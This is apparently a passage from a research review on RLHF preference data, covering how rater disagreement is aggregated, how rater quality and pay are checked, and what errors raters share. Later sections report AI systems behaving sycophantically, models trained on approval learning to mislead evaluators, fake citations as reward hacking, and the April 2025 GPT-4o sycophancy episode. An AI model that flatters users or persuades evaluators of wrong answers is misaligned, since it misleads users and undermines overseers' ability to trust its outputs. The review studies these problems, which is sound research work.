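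These samples are so small that chance could account for much of the gain. The researchers also downloaded their baseline reward model from the internet, but tried several learning rates for their own and kept the best. Ten answers from one language model may not vary as ten people's would. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular groups, the models often got the differences between the groups wrong.

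### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Chakraborty and colleagues train a reward model for each group without asking raters about their backgrounds. They start with two reward models, assign each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. Real people would be harder to sort, because they are less consistent than raters simulated by GPT-4 and may agree with one group about response length and another about politics.

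When each group has its own reward, a chatbot that serves everybody still needs a rule for choosing answers. Chakraborty and colleagues use a rule called max-min. At each step of training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model to raise that group's reward.

They tested the rule on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 comparing each trained model's answers to those of the starting model. For the minority group, a single reward model trained on a 10 to 1 split produced win rates of 45 to 46 per cent, while max-min produced 56 to 60 per cent. But max-min appears to have learned from groups of equal size. A single reward model trained on equal groups reached 52 to 54 per cent, so the fairer estimate of max-min's advantage is 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the result on a single prompt can shift a win rate by 2 points.

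Max-min also needs a common zero point, which can't be determined from comparisons because they measure only the gap between two scores. In the two-answer grant example, suppose both groups give B a score of 0. A then scores 2 for the well-off raters and −4 for the others, so max-min picks B to avoid the −4. If both groups give A a score of 0 instead, B scores −2 and 4, and max-min picks A to avoid the −2. The result changes even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. A developer therefore has to choose a reference point, such as the starting model's typical answer, and justify that choice.

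Personalised rewards avoid this conflict when the model can give different users different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes several approaches. A developer can split the reward into a shared part and a part specific to each user, train a small add-on to the model for each user, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt. Using the prompt is the simplest way to start because it doesn't change the model.

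Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. That figure supports personalisation in general, but it doesn't measure what personalised rewards would add to RLHF. Gârbacea also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for matters of style, such as how technical an answer is, but less so for a question about military service, where a model that learns each user's politics could tell everyone that they are right. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes safety limits that no user's preferences can override.

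Personalising the college chatbot would give each group the answer it prefers, but only if the system had information on which students were poor. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not think to mention her family's income.

### When several answers are acceptable

In ordinary comparisons, raters must choose a winner even if they would be happy with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this problem in Malaysia. One of their examples is the question of when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. Someone from Sabah might accept either date, but a reward model that learned to prefer 1957 would score 1963 lower.

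The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, and could accept as many as they liked. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. The share was 21.5 per cent if all three people had to accept an answer.

The 79 per cent figure is limited evidence that participants had reasons for accepting several answers. They accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, and the stricter figure would have been about 18 per cent. Participants' written explanations of their judgements are better evidence. In one case, two of three people accepted an answer about the use of Malay in a private company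 because it explained the tension between national identity and office norms.

Chua and colleagues argue that a diverse pool of raters can't help if the developer averages out their disagreements. But they didn't train a reward model, and their analysis keeps only the top answer to each prompt. A reward model would give a well-liked runner-up a high score too. The runner-up is more likely to disappear later, when the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, as the 54 to 46 split in the grant example shows.

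### Preferences that raters cannot express

However ratings are combined, they cover only the answers that raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the preferences the models displayed varied significantly less than the people's did. If a developer takes candidate answers from such models, some raters will never see an answer that reflects what they want.

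Suppose the college chatbot mentions the Pell Grant in only 2 per cent of its answers. When it writes two answers to the same question, the chance that exactly one mentions the grant is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9 per cent. Raters could therefore express a preference about the grant in only about 39 of 1,000 comparisons. If low-income raters make up 40 per cent of the pool, they would judge about 16 of those. In the other comparisons, they can choose only on tone, length or other differences between the answers.

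Recruiting more low-income raters would help slowly at best, and wouldn't help at all if the model never mentioned the grant. Asking the model for deliberately different answers would help more. If half of the answers mentioned the grant, about 500 of the 1,000 comparisons would test it. The paper proposes sampling methods that make candidate answers more varied, and its dataset is meant to capture preferences that existing methods can't learn. The paper doesn't recommend that a model follow every preference it learns, since a developer may still want to set limits.

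## Checking and paying raters without discarding dissent

Any method that keeps raters' disagreements also keeps their mistakes, so a developer will want to remove careless ratings first. But a careless rater and a thoughtful dissenter can both disagree with the majority, and their choices look the same in the training data.

Xu and colleagues want developers to keep sincere disagreement but reduce sloppiness and misunderstanding through better training, instructions and software. They concede that nobody can yet reliably tell sincere disagreement from the other two. Raters' written reasons help explain why they disagreed, but often don't show whether one of them made a mistake.

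### Estimating error rates from agreement

When several people rate the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, gives each rater a table of error rates, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains. It can therefore represent someone who often misses unsafe answers but rarely calls a safe one unsafe.

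The method can start from the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels. It then alternates between two steps, which *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) sets out formally. One step estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the current guess. The other updates the guess, giving more weight to raters with low error rates:

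probability that a label is true ∝ how common the label is × the chance that each rater would give the answer they gave if it were true

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dina judge the same ten comparisons. Four are about money between parents and grown children, and in the other six, one answer is clearer than the other. Ada, Ben and Cleo each misjudge a different one of those six and otherwise agree. Dina judges all six correctly, but in all four family comparisons, unlike the others, she prefers the answer that urges the child to help.

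Ada, Ben and Cleo match the majority vote 90 per cent of the time, and Dina matches it 60 per cent of the time. Taken as accuracies, these rates mean that a vote from any of the first three multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while Dina's vote multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If both answers to a family comparison start out equally likely and Dina disagrees with the other three, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are 9 × 9 × 9 / 1.5, or 486 to 1. Repeating the two steps until the estimates settle gives about 89 per cent for the other three and 58 per cent for Dina, although she is the only one who made no slips.

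Dina's score resembles that of someone who isn't reading. A rater who tossed a coin would match the majority on six or more of the ten comparisons 38 per cent of the time. But if that rater disagreed exactly four times, the chance that the disagreements would fall on the four family comparisons is 1 in 210. The pattern of Dina's answers shows that she has a view, and a single error rate discards that pattern. So does the usual summary score, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes as the rater's average chance of giving the correct label. In a pool of three raters like Dina and one like Ada, the same calculation would rate Ada as unreliable.

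Dawid and Skene's method works well when each item has a true label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With five ratings per item, it recovered 94.4 per cent of the true labels, against 87.3 per cent for a majority vote. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, its advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The family comparisons have no true label to recover, so the method would only report the majority's view with more confidence.

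A rater's score also depends on who else judged the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a good rater who looks unreliable because three of the five others who judged the same items are very unreliable. The method can't be used when only one rater judges each comparison, as in much preference data, because there are no other judgments to check against.

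### Whom an agreement filter removes

Some researchers remove raters before combining their labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which labelled videos for how engaged people looked, compared 1,690 raters with a reference standard and removed everyone who scored below 0.5 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. It then combined the remaining labels using Dawid and Skene's method. If the reference standard reflects one group's way of reading faces, such a filter removes people who read them differently.

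Even a modest filter can affect groups very unequally. A hypothetical screening test has 40 comparisons and requires 75 per cent agreement with the developer's staff, the same figure as OpenAI's soft cut-off for InstructGPT. Thirty comparisons are uncontroversial, and careful raters from groups A and B match the staff on 90 per cent of them. On the ten contested comparisons, careful raters from group A match the staff 80 per cent of the time and those from group B 30 per cent. The test would fail about 1 per cent of careful raters from group A and 40 per cent from group B.

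A test using only the thirty uncontroversial comparisons, with a pass mark of 23, would fail fewer than 1 per cent of careful raters from either group and 99.7 per cent of raters who choose at random. The contested comparisons barely help the test catch careless raters.

These figures are invented, but real groups sometimes differ by this much on single items. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, a reference label of "safe" would have marked Black raters as wrong about twice as often as White raters. The effect on the whole pool depends on how many such items the test contains. To measure it, a developer would have to record the backgrounds of both rejected and hired raters.

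A filter based on raters' consistency with themselves might treat groups more equally, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that background barely predicted inconsistency.

### Training on comparisons that divide raters

A developer can also filter comparisons instead of people, keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this with human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters had split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 had preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

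The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One model used the comparisons with the lowest agreement, one used those with the highest, one used a spread of agreement levels, and one used a random sample. On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the model trained on low agreement was clearly the least accurate, and the model trained on the spread was the most accurate.

They also checked how well each reward model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

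| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that rater agreement mostly reflects how much two summaries differ in quality. A model learns to spot obvious faults from easy comparisons, and subtler qualities such as relevance from harder ones. But when raters split 11 to 11, the label is arbitrary, so a model trained only on such pairs has little to learn from. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarising model, the one trained on a spread of agreement levels again gave the best results, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs gave the worst. They scored the summaries by how many words and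 phrases they shared with reference summaries, which is a crude test of quality.

The differences between the better sets may not be reliable. The random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread, yet the two models' correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. A gap that large suggests that results vary a good deal by chance. The best-supported finding is that comparisons with very low agreement make poor training data on their own. The experiment sorted comparisons, not raters, so it doesn't show that a developer should remove dissenting raters.

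### Checks on one rater at a time

The table shows how often different raters would pass several checks that don't compare a rater's opinions with anyone else's. It assumes that the correct answer is on the left as often as on the right, that it is the longer answer as often as the shorter one, and that a careful rater changes their mind on one repeated item in twenty.

| Rater | Same pair again | Same pair with the order swapped | Instructed attention check | Question with a known answer |
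|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully, with or without the majority | 95% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Showing a rater the same pair of answers twice can detect random choices. Swapping the order of the answers the second time also detects a habit of picking one side, so developers have little reason to repeat a pair without swapping it. Neither method detects a rater who always picks the longer answer. Raters can also game the check by remembering their earlier choices, which is easier if the repeat comes soon after the original.

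Repeated comparisons can also penalise honest raters who have no preference, though letting them declare a tie would reduce this. Xu and colleagues argue that ties are informative too, because they show that a rater values two answers equally.

An instructed attention check is an instruction in the prompt to select a particular answer. It detects raters who don't read the prompt, but not those who read the prompt and ignore the answers. Raters who know about these checks can also pass by skimming for the words "attention check".

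Response times are best at catching raters who choose too quickly to have read the answers. Two answers of 150 words each take about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses within five seconds can't have read both. A long response time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the rater may have left the page open while doing something else. Raters can get around a minimum time by waiting, and a strict maximum would penalise people who read in a second language. A more useful sign is whether a rater takes longer over longer answers, though a determined cheat could imitate that too.

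### Questions with known answers

Developers also hide questions with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. Each should have a clear right answer, because developers can't identify careless raters using a question on which careful raters disagree. It should also look like the other questions, so that raters don't try harder on it.

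The researchers find such questions by picking the comparisons that an existing reward model predicts with the highest confidence. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded label on over 90 per cent of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. They suggest that experts then check the selection. Those experts should include people from any group likely to dissent, because a reward model can predict a majority view with high confidence even when a minority sincerely rejects it.

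The number of golden questions also matters. A rater who tosses a coin has a 25 per cent chance of getting two right, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of getting ten right. But requiring a perfect score can be too strict. If careful raters each have a 5 per cent chance of disagreeing with each supposedly clear answer, only 36 per cent of them would get all 20 questions right on a 20-question check. Using more questions and allowing a few misses is fairer.

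Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. Workers who share tricks in private groups could also share the answers. Golden questions offer little protection against raters who paste their work into a chatbot, which would probably pass because the questions were easy for another language model.

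The researchers tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine prompts and chose the safer of two answers to each. For half of the participants, two of the nine were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The table gives accuracy on the other seven questions.

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
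|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters slightly better than instructed checks did, but the evidence is weak. One question out of seven is worth 14 percentage points, so the two differences are less than a third of a question apart. The instructed checks may also have confused careful raters. In one, the user asked how to make an ex-partner feel bad, and raters were instructed to select the answer that explained how. But they were supposed to choose the safer answer, and the instruction appeared inside the user's prompt, so a conscientious rater could reasonably have ignored it.

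All nine questions had fairly clear answers, so the test shows something about attention and competence, but not whether people who pass golden questions also answer contested ones thoughtfully.

### What an employer can observe

Two papers from 2025 treat paying raters as a principal–agent problem, the economist's term for hiring someone whose effort you can't see. The employer sees only the results of its checks, so it announces a rule linking pay to them. The rater then decides how much care to take by weighing the expected pay against the effort.

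Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of checking. Let a be the share of comparisons that the rater judges carefully, and suppose that the rater tosses a coin for the rest. In an audit, an expert judges some of the same comparisons, and the employer counts how often the two agree:

agreement with the expert = (1 + a × c)/2

Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to prefer the same answer. If each has a 75 per cent chance of preferring answer A, c is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 62.5 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of comparisons agrees 60 per cent of the time.

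The alternative is to repeat some comparisons and count how often the rater makes the same choice. If careful raters change their answer on a share d/2 of repeats, the formula becomes:

agreement with oneself = (1 + a × (1 − d))/2

When d is 0.1, the fully careful rater is consistent 95 per cent of the time and the other rater 86 per cent. To keep the chance of misjudging either rater to 5 per cent or less, an employer would need about 110 repeats or about 4,100 audited comparisons.

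Real preference data contain many close calls of this kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four datasets, even an ideal auditor who knew how the public would divide on each comparison would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per rater. They point out that an employer who could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the rating. Checking raters for self-consistency also works for dissenters like Dina, who would give the same answer twice.

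However, the check can't separate carelessness from difficulty. A careful rater who changes their answer on 10 per cent of repeats is 90 per cent consistent, but so is a rater who answers a fifth of them at random and never wavers on the rest. An employer who repeated mostly close calls would penalise careful raters for being inconsistent on difficult comparisons.

The formula also assumes that a rater is careful on both occasions or on neither. If lapses are independent, a rater who is careful 80 per cent of the time is careful on both occasions only 64 per cent of the time. Even if their opinions never change, they would be consistent in 82 per cent of cases instead of 90, and an employer using the formula would estimate that they were careful only 64 per cent of the time. The check would still rank raters in the right order, but a fixed pass mark would be too harsh.

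### Bonuses and proportional pay

Suppose the employer repeats 50 comparisons and pays a bonus to raters who are consistent on at least 40. With d at 0.1, a rater who is careful 80 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of the bonus. Being careful 90 per cent of the time raises that chance to about 99 per cent, so raters have almost no reason to be more careful than that. If the employer raises the pass mark, careful raters risk losing the bonus through bad luck and will want higher pay to accept that risk.

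Proportional pay, such as 20 cents for each consistent repeat, avoids the sharp cut-off. A rater whose care rises by 10 percentage points earns about 45 cents more on average, whether they start at 50 per cent or 90.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the loss to the employer compared with an ideal case in which it could observe effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to:

all-or-nothing bonus: 1/√(n log n)

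proportional pay: 1/n

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by 56 per cent with a bonus and by 75 per cent with proportional pay. The paper proves that no payment rule reduces the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay. This result applies to large numbers of checks, so a bonus might still cause a smaller loss when there are few. It also depends on raters disliking risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, a well-chosen proportional rule would cause no loss at all.

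Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for bonuses to a broad class of checks, including golden questions. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of error falls exponentially as evidence grows. Here it falls much more slowly because raters react to the test. With more checks, they know more precisely how much care will earn the bonus, and they can relax until they are just above that level.

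Both papers accept that it may not be ideal for raters to be as careful as possible, since at some point extra care costs more than the improvement in the data is worth. This fits the experiments with flipped labels, in which small numbers of random errors did limited damage.

The theorems don't cover raters who take shortcuts. Always picking the longer answer takes no effort and is perfectly consistent, so it is the most profitable strategy under either payment rule. Paying for consistency could therefore lead raters who choose at random, which only weakens the preference signal, to follow a rule that can reverse it. Golden questions in which the shorter answer is often correct would make always picking the longer one less profitable. Paying for agreement with other raters creates a different problem, because it rewards Dina for guessing what Ada, Ben and Cleo will say.

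### Ordinary users as raters

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and lets them pick the one they prefer. Users know what they wanted from their question, but the company doesn't pay them and can't easily insert golden questions or repeats into their conversations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than chance, while careless users will pick each model about equally. If μ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users, and a is a user's level of attention, then:

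chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + a × (μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74 per cent of the time, a half-attentive user 62 per cent and a careless user 50 per cent. An algorithm estimates how attention varies across all users, then uses each user's record to estimate that user's attention.

The company has to learn μ from another source, because a 60 per cent preference for the stronger model could come from fully attentive users when μ is 0.6, or from users who are only 20 per cent attentive when μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by asking experts to label a few tens of comparisons.

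Their experiment simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. When a user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. The researchers then trained a language model with DPO, either on everyone's choices or on those of the 80 per cent of users with the highest estimated attention. The table gives win rates over the untrained model in one set of tests. In the last column, the filter used the users' true attention, which a real company wouldn't know.

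| Stronger model's win rate (μ) | All users | Filter by estimated attention | Filter by true attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering out careless users helped when the two models differed in quality. When both were the same model, filtering didn't help, because there was no way to tell from users' choices who was paying attention. In other tests, filtering raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points. When too many users were removed, the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality, and the best cut-off depended on how many users were careless.

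All of the simulated users shared one reward model's preferences, so the experiment contained no dissenters. A real user might prefer brief answers, which the weaker model could be the one to write. She might then choose the weaker model 70 per cent of the time, even after reading every word. Because the formula doesn't allow attention below zero, the algorithm would give her about the lowest score possible. The more consistently she followed her own preference, the more strongly her choices would count as evidence of inattention.

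Attention on easy comparisons may also be a poor guide to attention on hard ones. A 98 per cent win rate suggests that the better answer is often obvious at a glance, so a user who only glances can look attentive. Deliberately weaker answers are also less useful to people who came to the chatbot for help.

### Pay, training, instructions and fatigue

The Prolific experiment doesn't show whether bonuses make people more careful, because it compared two kinds of check, and both groups could earn a bonus worth half their base pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the effects of different contracts from assumed preferences about money and effort, without hiring anyone under them. To test the theory, an employer could randomly assign raters to flat pay, a bonus or proportional pay, keep average earnings equal, and measure care with checks that don't affect pay.

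Discussion can greatly increase agreement. In the Reddit summary project, according to Gooding and Mansoor, the researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. After they talked the comparisons over, agreement rose to about 95 per cent. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, and others may have deferred to a persuasive colleague. Either outcome is useful if raters are there to extend the developer's judgement, but if they are there to represent the public, talking them into agreement could remove the differences the developer hired them to express.

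Instructions matter partly because raters interpret common words differently. Gooding and Mansoor cite a review that found over 200 variations in the terms used in rating guidelines. Defining "helpful" in the guidelines could make careful raters agree more often without changing anyone's values. Telling raters which side to favour on a contested question would also raise agreement, but by replacing their views with the developer's.

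Fatigue complicates all of these methods because they treat attention as a fixed trait. A rater might be careful on 95 per cent of comparisons in the first hour and 55 per cent in the last. Checks placed only at the start would miss the decline, and an average over the whole shift would understate how careful the early ratings were. Cai and Li suggest estimating attention for each comparison instead of each person, since people may read long answers less closely. That would also help preserve dissent, because a developer could drop a tired dissenter's last hour of ratings and keep the rest.

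Neither of the two papers on incentives trained a model on the choices of the people it checked, so the link between real raters' measured attention and a model's behaviour is still mostly inferred. A direct test would train one model on comparisons from raters who passed hidden checks and another on the same number of comparisons from raters who failed, using the same prompts. New judges would then compare the models' answers. These judges should include people who share the dissenters' views, because other judges could still prefer the first model even if the checks had removed dissent along with carelessness.

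## Mistakes that attentive and varied raters share

If most people like answers that agree with them, or trust answers that look well sourced, raters from forty countries who pass every hidden attention check may still make the same mistake on the same comparison. Hiring more such raters or repeating the comparison would not correct it.

### Preferring the answer that agrees

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and the reward models trained on their ratings sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

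But agreeing with a user who has the facts right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets: Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, votes from users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. A Gemini model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, its verdict on whether the agreement was appropriate matched the human majority 92 per cent of the time.

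| | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater preferred the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Rater preferred the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead for agreement, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Lead for agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

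Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of that agreement was deserved, but Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong, by a worrying 23.4 points. However, the two answers there usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

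Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools of raters may better capture people's dislike of undeserved agreement. Community Alignment's raters did penalise it slightly, which is the most encouraging sign in this data that diversity helps. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. To find out whether the raters caused the difference, researchers would have to give representative and unrepresentative pools the same pairs of answers.

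People favour agreement more when they are judging their own conversations. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. On a test of factual questions in which a user kept pressing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

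The researchers then had 398 people each use one of the versions, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Disagreement lowered the ratings, but the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. The participants weren't rating the factual answers from the test, so the results don't show that they preferred wrong answers. Still, training on their ratings would push a model away from the version that best withstood pressure.

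People's preferences also depend on what the developer asks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If a developer had asked the same people which chatbot gave the most useful advice, a different one might have won.

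Users sometimes can't report a problem because they don't know about it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Feedback that confirmed their guesses made them less likely to find the rule and more confident that they had. Even among those who never found it, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points. A user in that position would probably give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

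### Answers that look right

Raters can also accept a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to their own opinions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, although nobody had trained them to mislead.

The researchers then rewarded models only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test, so the reward couldn't be fooled in this way. The models were correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, training hadn't rewarded good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often marked that they were unsure. Approval depended heavily on how persuasive the explanation was.

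Citations create a similar gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference collection skips this laborious step.

Consider again the question about boiling green beans. One answer gives a boiling time and attributes it to an official canning guide that contains no such advice. The other correctly says to use a pressure canner but cites nothing. Suppose 70 per cent of attentive lay raters choose the first answer if they don't look up the guide, and 5 per cent choose it if they do. If a share v of raters look it up, the support for the dangerous answer is:

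0.70 × (1 − v) + 0.05 × v = 0.70 − 0.65v

If only 20 per cent of raters check, the dangerous answer wins 57 per cent of comparisons, however large the pool of raters. Its share falls below half once 31 per cent check.

Extra time therefore helps only if raters use it to check answers. Suppose a rating takes one minute without a check and six with one. In 1,000 minutes, raters can produce 1,000 unchecked ratings, 70 per cent of which favour the wrong answer. If they check 40 per cent of their ratings, they produce only 333 in the same time, but 56 per cent of those favour the right answer. The smaller dataset is better because the raters share the same error. If most raters were right and their errors were independent, the 1,000 quick ratings could easily be more useful.

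A canning specialist would need no extra time, because she already knows that boiling isn't enough, but her training wouldn't protect her from being swayed by a flattering answer about her own essay. Discussion between raters may not help either, because it can raise agreement without correcting a mistake they share.

Length is harder to separate from real faults. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had AI judges score 1,200 answers from Gemini models for sycophancy, and longer answers were rated slightly more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.18. Length may have biased the judges, or long answers may contain more flattery because praise takes words. On prompts that invited the model to praise the user's ego, the correlation was −0.16, since the most flattering answers were short and effusive. Penalising long answers would miss these.

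### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after making the public's ratings a larger part of its training. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

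The update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The people who press those buttons are a far larger and more varied group than any pool of hired raters. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

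OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some testers who were experts in how OpenAI wanted its model to behave said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Users could press a button to report whether they liked an answer, but OpenAI couldn't tell from this whether they liked it for a bad reason.

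The episode is a warning about relying on large numbers of ratings, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### How a model can do better than its raters

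If raters' errors are mostly independent, training can produce a model that makes fewer mistakes than any single rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that combining ratings recovers the signal when raters understand the criterion the same way, hold stable views, and use a rating form that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons with clear differences in quality meet these conditions.

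Suppose 100 raters each judge four comparisons between safe and unsafe canning advice, and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking the safe advice. Most of the 400 choices will almost certainly be right, as in the jury theorem. If the reward model learns what the safe answers have in common, it will score them about 0.41 higher than the unsafe ones.

Training the language model then exaggerates this lead, as it did in the Pell Grant example. With a weight of 0.1 on the usual penalty, a model that starts out giving safe advice half the time ends up giving it 98 per cent of the time, although every rater was wrong 40 per cent of the time. The developer might not notice the improvement in the reward model, which would appear only 60 per cent accurate if tested against new choices by the same raters.

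The same arithmetic can make a model worse than its raters by amplifying a mild bias they share. If raters choose an undeserved compliment over honest criticism 60 per cent of the time, the trained model will flatter 98 per cent of the time.

### Labels corrected by a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested whether a model could improve on human labels using little besides those labels. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and had it score the same pairs. They flipped the label wherever the model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one, which changed 25 per cent of the labels. Doing the same with comparisons of Reddit summaries changed 20 per cent.

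A reward model can correct wrong labels in its own training data because its score for each pair also reflects patterns in the other pairs. If raters usually reject answers that ignore the question, a label that favours such an answer stands out.

The researchers then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of a model trained only on example answers. Training on the flipped labels raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent for dialogue and from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent for summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the gain for dialogue is probably real but the gain for summaries could be chance. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

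The dialogue result is direct evidence that the original labels don't set a maximum. But it has the same weaknesses as the experiment in which GPT-4 cleaned Anthropic's labels. The AI judge may have the same preferences as the model that changed the labels, and some of the labels that model changed may have recorded sincere views. Like Dr. DPO, the method would also treat a shortcut as correct if most raters followed it.

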